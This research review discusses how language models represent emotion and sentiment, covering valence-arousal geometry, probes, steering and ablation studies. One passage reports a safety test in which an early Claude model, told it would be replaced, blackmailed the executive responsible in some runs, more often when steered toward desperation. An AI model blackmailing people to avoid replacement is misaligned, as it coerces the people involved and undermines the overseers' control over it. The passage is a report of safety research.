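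The choice of stories also matters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found this with two smaller models, using nine stories per emotion from two different writers. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 on stories written by Google's Gemma-4-E4B, but never exceeded 0.21 on stories written by Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland. The correlation with valence depended much less on the writer, peaking at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

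The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "the valence direction". In Apertus, the first component was almost unrelated to valence until about halfway through the network. In Gemma, it matched valence best in the first half, and the match dropped sharply around layer 18. The similarities among Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed at that point, so the model probably kept the information, and some other difference probably became larger and replaced valence as the first component. The direction that best matched valence also varied between layers, although some of this variation may be noise because there were only nine stories per emotion.

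### A circle, a V or a line

Psychologists often draw the emotions in a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, report such a circle in three Llama and Qwen models. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged each model's activations over Reddit comments that people had labelled with that emotion. They then had the model rate the names of the emotions for valence and arousal, and fitted two directions along which the averages best matched the ratings.

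The paper's measure of roundness is the emotions' average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio was 4.08 for Llama 3.1-8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. It would be infinite for a perfect ring and 2.83 for points spread evenly over a filled disc, so the emotions in the largest model are no more ring-like than a filled disc. The fitting also makes a circle easier to find, because directions chosen to match the ratings will tend to reproduce any circle the ratings form.

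A check on 44,728 English words is more informative, because the researchers did not fit the directions to these words' ratings. Projections onto the valence direction correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, but projections onto the arousal direction reached only 0.23. The low arousal correlation may be partly a limitation of the test, since isolated words give little sense of how calm or agitated a situation is.

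Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of Reddit comments but found that emotions form a V instead of a circle. They trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions from a model's activations, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. On the resulting map, neutral comments sit at the point of the V, positive emotions lie along one arm, and negative emotions lie along the other. In this arrangement, arousal rises with the strength of a feeling, whether the feeling is pleasant or not.

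Suppose neutral text is at (0, 0), joy at (2, 2) and anger at (−2, 2). The straight line from joy to anger has length 4. The V-shaped route through neutral has length 2 × √8, or about 5.7, so it is 1.41 times as long. For most pairs in Gemma-2-9B, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.80. Choi and Weber call the bend modest and the space "almost Euclidean".

A straight direction can track sentiment despite a bend like this. In the example, the first coordinate puts anger, neutral text and joy in the right order, at −2, 0 and 2. A probe could get a perfect score on a task like Keeman's using only the second coordinate, which is 2 for both joy and anger and 0 for neutral text.

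### Situations without emotion words

Prompts that differ in a single detail give better evidence about what the emotion vectors track. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, a user says that they took Tylenol, that the pain is gone and that they feel great, then asks for help getting more. The versions differ only in the dose, which is either a safe 1,000 milligrams or a potentially fatal 8,000. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active with the larger dose, especially at the last token before the model's reply.

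The balance of pleasant and unpleasant words can't explain this result, because only the number changes. The model may have stored an association between large doses of Tylenol and overdose warnings, so the result doesn't require elaborate reasoning. But that association has to involve the drug and the number together, which a table of fixed word scores can't represent.

The dose test also counts against treating these vectors as representations of sentiment. In both versions, the writer is delighted with the drug and the tone of the message is the same, but the vector's activation changes with the danger. Of the six properties that usually agree in ordinary reviews, the vector most closely matches how good or bad the events are. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise interpret it as an assessment of the situation, not as the speaker's expressed emotion.

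In another pair of prompts, a user says that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers differed between the two prompts mainly at "hard" and "good". The later layers still differed during the party description, so they carry the emotional context forward. This rules out a score that depends only on the current word, but not a running total of word scores, which would also stay different throughout the description.

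Negation is harder to explain by adding up word scores. The early layers responded to an emotion word in much the same way whether a user claimed to be feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. By the later layers, the vector's value was still clearly positive without the "not" and close to zero with it, a difference that a fixed score for each word can't produce.

The value fell to zero and did not become negative, whereas in the experiments by Tigges and colleagues, the sentiment of "fail" changed sign after "never". Someone who isn't happy may be calm, bored or puzzled, so zero is a sensible value for a happiness vector, but "not good" in a review nearly always means bad. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose. Still, the difference is what we would expect if the vectors for individual emotions represent more than points on a scale from good to bad.

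### Whose feeling it is

A review might say, "My husband loves this armchair, but I can't wait to get rid of it." The reviewer dislikes the chair and her husband likes it, and a single running total for the whole text can't record both attitudes.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and are both mentioned again later. When one text referred back to a calm friend as "her", for example, the vector for the friend's emotion rose in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A running total of sentiment should not change at a pronoun, so the model must keep some record of who feels what and retrieve it when that person is mentioned again.

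In conversations, the vectors mostly reflect the emotional tone of whoever is speaking. The researchers wrote eight user messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the message. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. The values at the end of the user's message were nearly unrelated to those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The values just before the reply predicted those during it (r = 0.87), so by that point the vectors reflect the tone of the text to come.

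The model also represents the other speaker's emotion, but along directions nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions by generating dialogues in which they set the two speakers' emotions independently. The current-speaker directions were much the same for the human user, the AI assistant and characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, regardless of identity.

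A probe trained on reviews probably finds something like the current speaker's directions, because the writer is usually the only speaker in a review. It could be very accurate on the reviewer's own opinion but miss the husband's.

Finally, the researchers looked for a record of a character's mood that stays active even when the character isn't showing it. They generated dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from 15 options, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues, the classifier was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and between 71% and 83% of the time in the other conditions.

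Despite these scores, the classifier failed on ordinary documents. Its values there were very low, and the passages where it responded most strongly had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Held-out dialogues from the same generator would share those quirks, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

The model might still store a lasting record in a form that a linear probe can't read, so the failed search doesn't rule one out. Or the model might not need one, because a transformer can use attention to look up a person's emotion in earlier tokens when it becomes relevant, as it seems to do at "her". OpenAI's 2017 network had no attention, so it had to carry everything forward in its units. If current models look up sentiment in the same way as emotion, they may still be able to retrieve a reviewer's verdict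 even when the sentiment value is near zero halfway through a list of a kettle's dimensions.

### Choices, and the difference between representing and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Activities with higher values on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

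They then steered with one vector at a time, applying it only to the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the first change would raise an activity's chance of beating one that had the same score from 50% to about 77%, and the second would lower it to about 15%.

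This resembles the test with rows A and B that could show whether a sentiment direction carries a verdict. The researchers changed the activation where the model reads about the activity, and the model answered with only a letter, A or B. A vector that only made pleasant words more likely should not affect which letter it chooses. The change was half the average size of the activation, which is large enough that it may have put the model in an unusual state. But across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlations (r = 0.85), which disruption alone would not explain. The model seems to use something like goodness when it chooses. However, the preference belongs to the assistant character it writes as, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same information to judge someone else's opinion.

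Valence alone can't explain all of the vectors' effects. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. If only valence mattered, "happy" and "sad" should have had opposite effects, but steering towards either made blackmail less common.

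Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on that of a person under the influence of an emotion and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience. A novelist can represent a character's terror in detail without being afraid. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, so the rise in "terrified" after an overdose is evidence of what the model represents, but not of whether it feels anything.

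### Emotion vectors on sentiment tasks

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tested how much of sentiment these emotion directions capture by comparing them with a sentiment direction in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. The researchers extracted directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from labelled Reddit comments. They built the sentiment direction separately, by subtracting the average activation on unfavourable texts from the average on favourable ones.

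The space spanned by the eight emotions contained between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, while random spaces of the same size contained about 1% or less. Equivalently, the closest direction within the emotion space has a cosine of 0.64 to 0.82 with the sentiment direction. Sentiment and emotion overlap heavily in these models, but a third or more of the sentiment direction's squared length lies outside the emotion space.

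Probes that received only the eight emotion scores give a similar picture:

| Input to the probe | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | SST, 0.5B | SST, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion scores | 88.66% | 90.70% | 81.88% | 79.13% |
| Whole activation | 91.70% | 93.46% | 89.11% | 91.28% |

The emotion scores come within about three points of the whole activation on tweets, but fall seven to twelve points short on film reviews. This is probably because tweets often express feelings, while reviewers also make judgments that involve little emotion. "Competently made, if familiar" is mild praise but expresses no obvious joy, love, excitement or gratitude. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

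Removing the whole emotion space reduced the models' own accuracy by more than nine points on tweets, and by 1.5 and 4.2 points on SST. Activations have much larger components in this space than in a random one, so removing it also disturbs them more. When the researchers scaled the removal down to the size of random removals, the extra loss was 2.4 and 1.1 points on tweets. On SST it was under 0.7 points in both models, and not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

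The scaling makes these losses hard to interpret. The size of the disturbance grows with the square of the fraction removed, and the published sizes imply that the matched version removed only about 40% of the emotional component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. We would expect a small loss if most of the component is still there. The study's conclusion that the results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism" is fair, since any damage could come from sentiment information that happens to lie in the emotion space.

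*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an apparently much larger effect. In three models, removing one valence axis, built from the average activations for nine emotions, reduced accuracy on SST by at least 12 standard deviations more than removing random directions did, and by 196 in one model. Standard deviations exaggerate the effect here because random removals lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points and probably varied very little, so even a moderate loss could be dozens of standard deviations larger.

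The accuracy also came from a logistic regression the researchers trained on the same layer's activations. So the experiment, like Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the sentiment unit, shows what an added classifier depends on. It is good evidence that valence and sentiment overlap in the activations, but weak evidence that the model uses the overlap.

### The same verdict in different tones

Models might also represent sentiment differently in each style of writing. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this with 221 invented events, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), producing 3,536 texts. In one event, a restaurant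 changes the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote of "unnecessary delays for the patrons" in the formal complaint, and in the casual one it wrote that the change "ended up making us wait longer".

For each event and style, the researchers subtracted the activation on the bad outcome from the activation on the good one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. When averaged across tones or across audiences, the differences were almost parallel to the shared direction (median cosine between 0.953 and 0.975). But for an individual pair of texts, the shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference.

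Both figures can be right because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each pair. Suppose every difference has a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 2 that is unrelated from one pair to the next. The shared part is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the squared length, and the cosine for one pair is only 0.45. Averaging over 33 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to 2/√33, or about 0.35, and the cosine rises to

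$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35^2}} \approx 0.94$$

With 132 unrelated pairs, one for each of the 33 events in each of the four tones, the cosine would be 0.985. The published cosines lie between these two values, as they would if the four versions of an event share some peculiarities. A high cosine therefore shows that the shared direction is real and reproducible, but not that most of the difference between praise and complaint lies along it.

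Some of the remaining 70% to 83% is systematic. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone or audience from what was left of a difference, much more accurately than with shuffled labels. Both texts in a pair have the same tone, so subtraction should cancel anything that formal writing always adds. The remainder must therefore reflect an interaction between tone and sentiment, in which formal praise differs from formal complaint in a different way than casual praise differs from casual complaint.

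Du and colleagues conclude that tone and audience affect how the models represent sentiment. A simpler explanation is that tone and audience affect word choice. A formal writer complains with "inadequately" and a casual one with "confusing", so the words that distinguish complaint from praise depend on the style. Averaged static word vectors would presumably also show sentiment interacting with tone and audience, and running the same analysis on them would show how much of the interaction in the models goes beyond vocabulary.

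The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it used a different kind of direction. For each tone, the researchers took the average difference between texts in that tone and texts in all four tones, across good and bad outcomes, and removed any component along the shared sentiment direction. Adding the result to Llama's activation moved its writing towards the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons with other versions, according to GPT-4o, and 150 of 152 texts kept the right outcome. This is good evidence that the model can vary tone and sentiment separately, which if anything supports treating tone as a property that accompanies sentiment rather than as part of it.

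Some of the remainder could still belong to sentiment in a broader sense, because a full account of an opinion includes what it is about, and two complaints may object to different things, such as the delay and the rudeness of the message. But a direction can account for a small share of the squared difference and still determine most of the model's verdict. In Pythia-2.8B, removing one direction eliminated about three-quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy on short film reviews. A similar test here would remove the shared direction and the remainder separately, to see which removal changes the model's answers about whether the customer was satisfied.

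Even the shared direction may not represent the writer's attitude, because the texts in each pair also differ in how the event turned out. "People had to wait longer" describes a bad outcome, whether or not the writer minds. Separating the two would require pairs in which the outcome stays the same and the attitude changes. For example, two diners might both write that their table was an hour late, with one adding that the delay ruined the evening and the other that the hour in the bar was the best part of the night.
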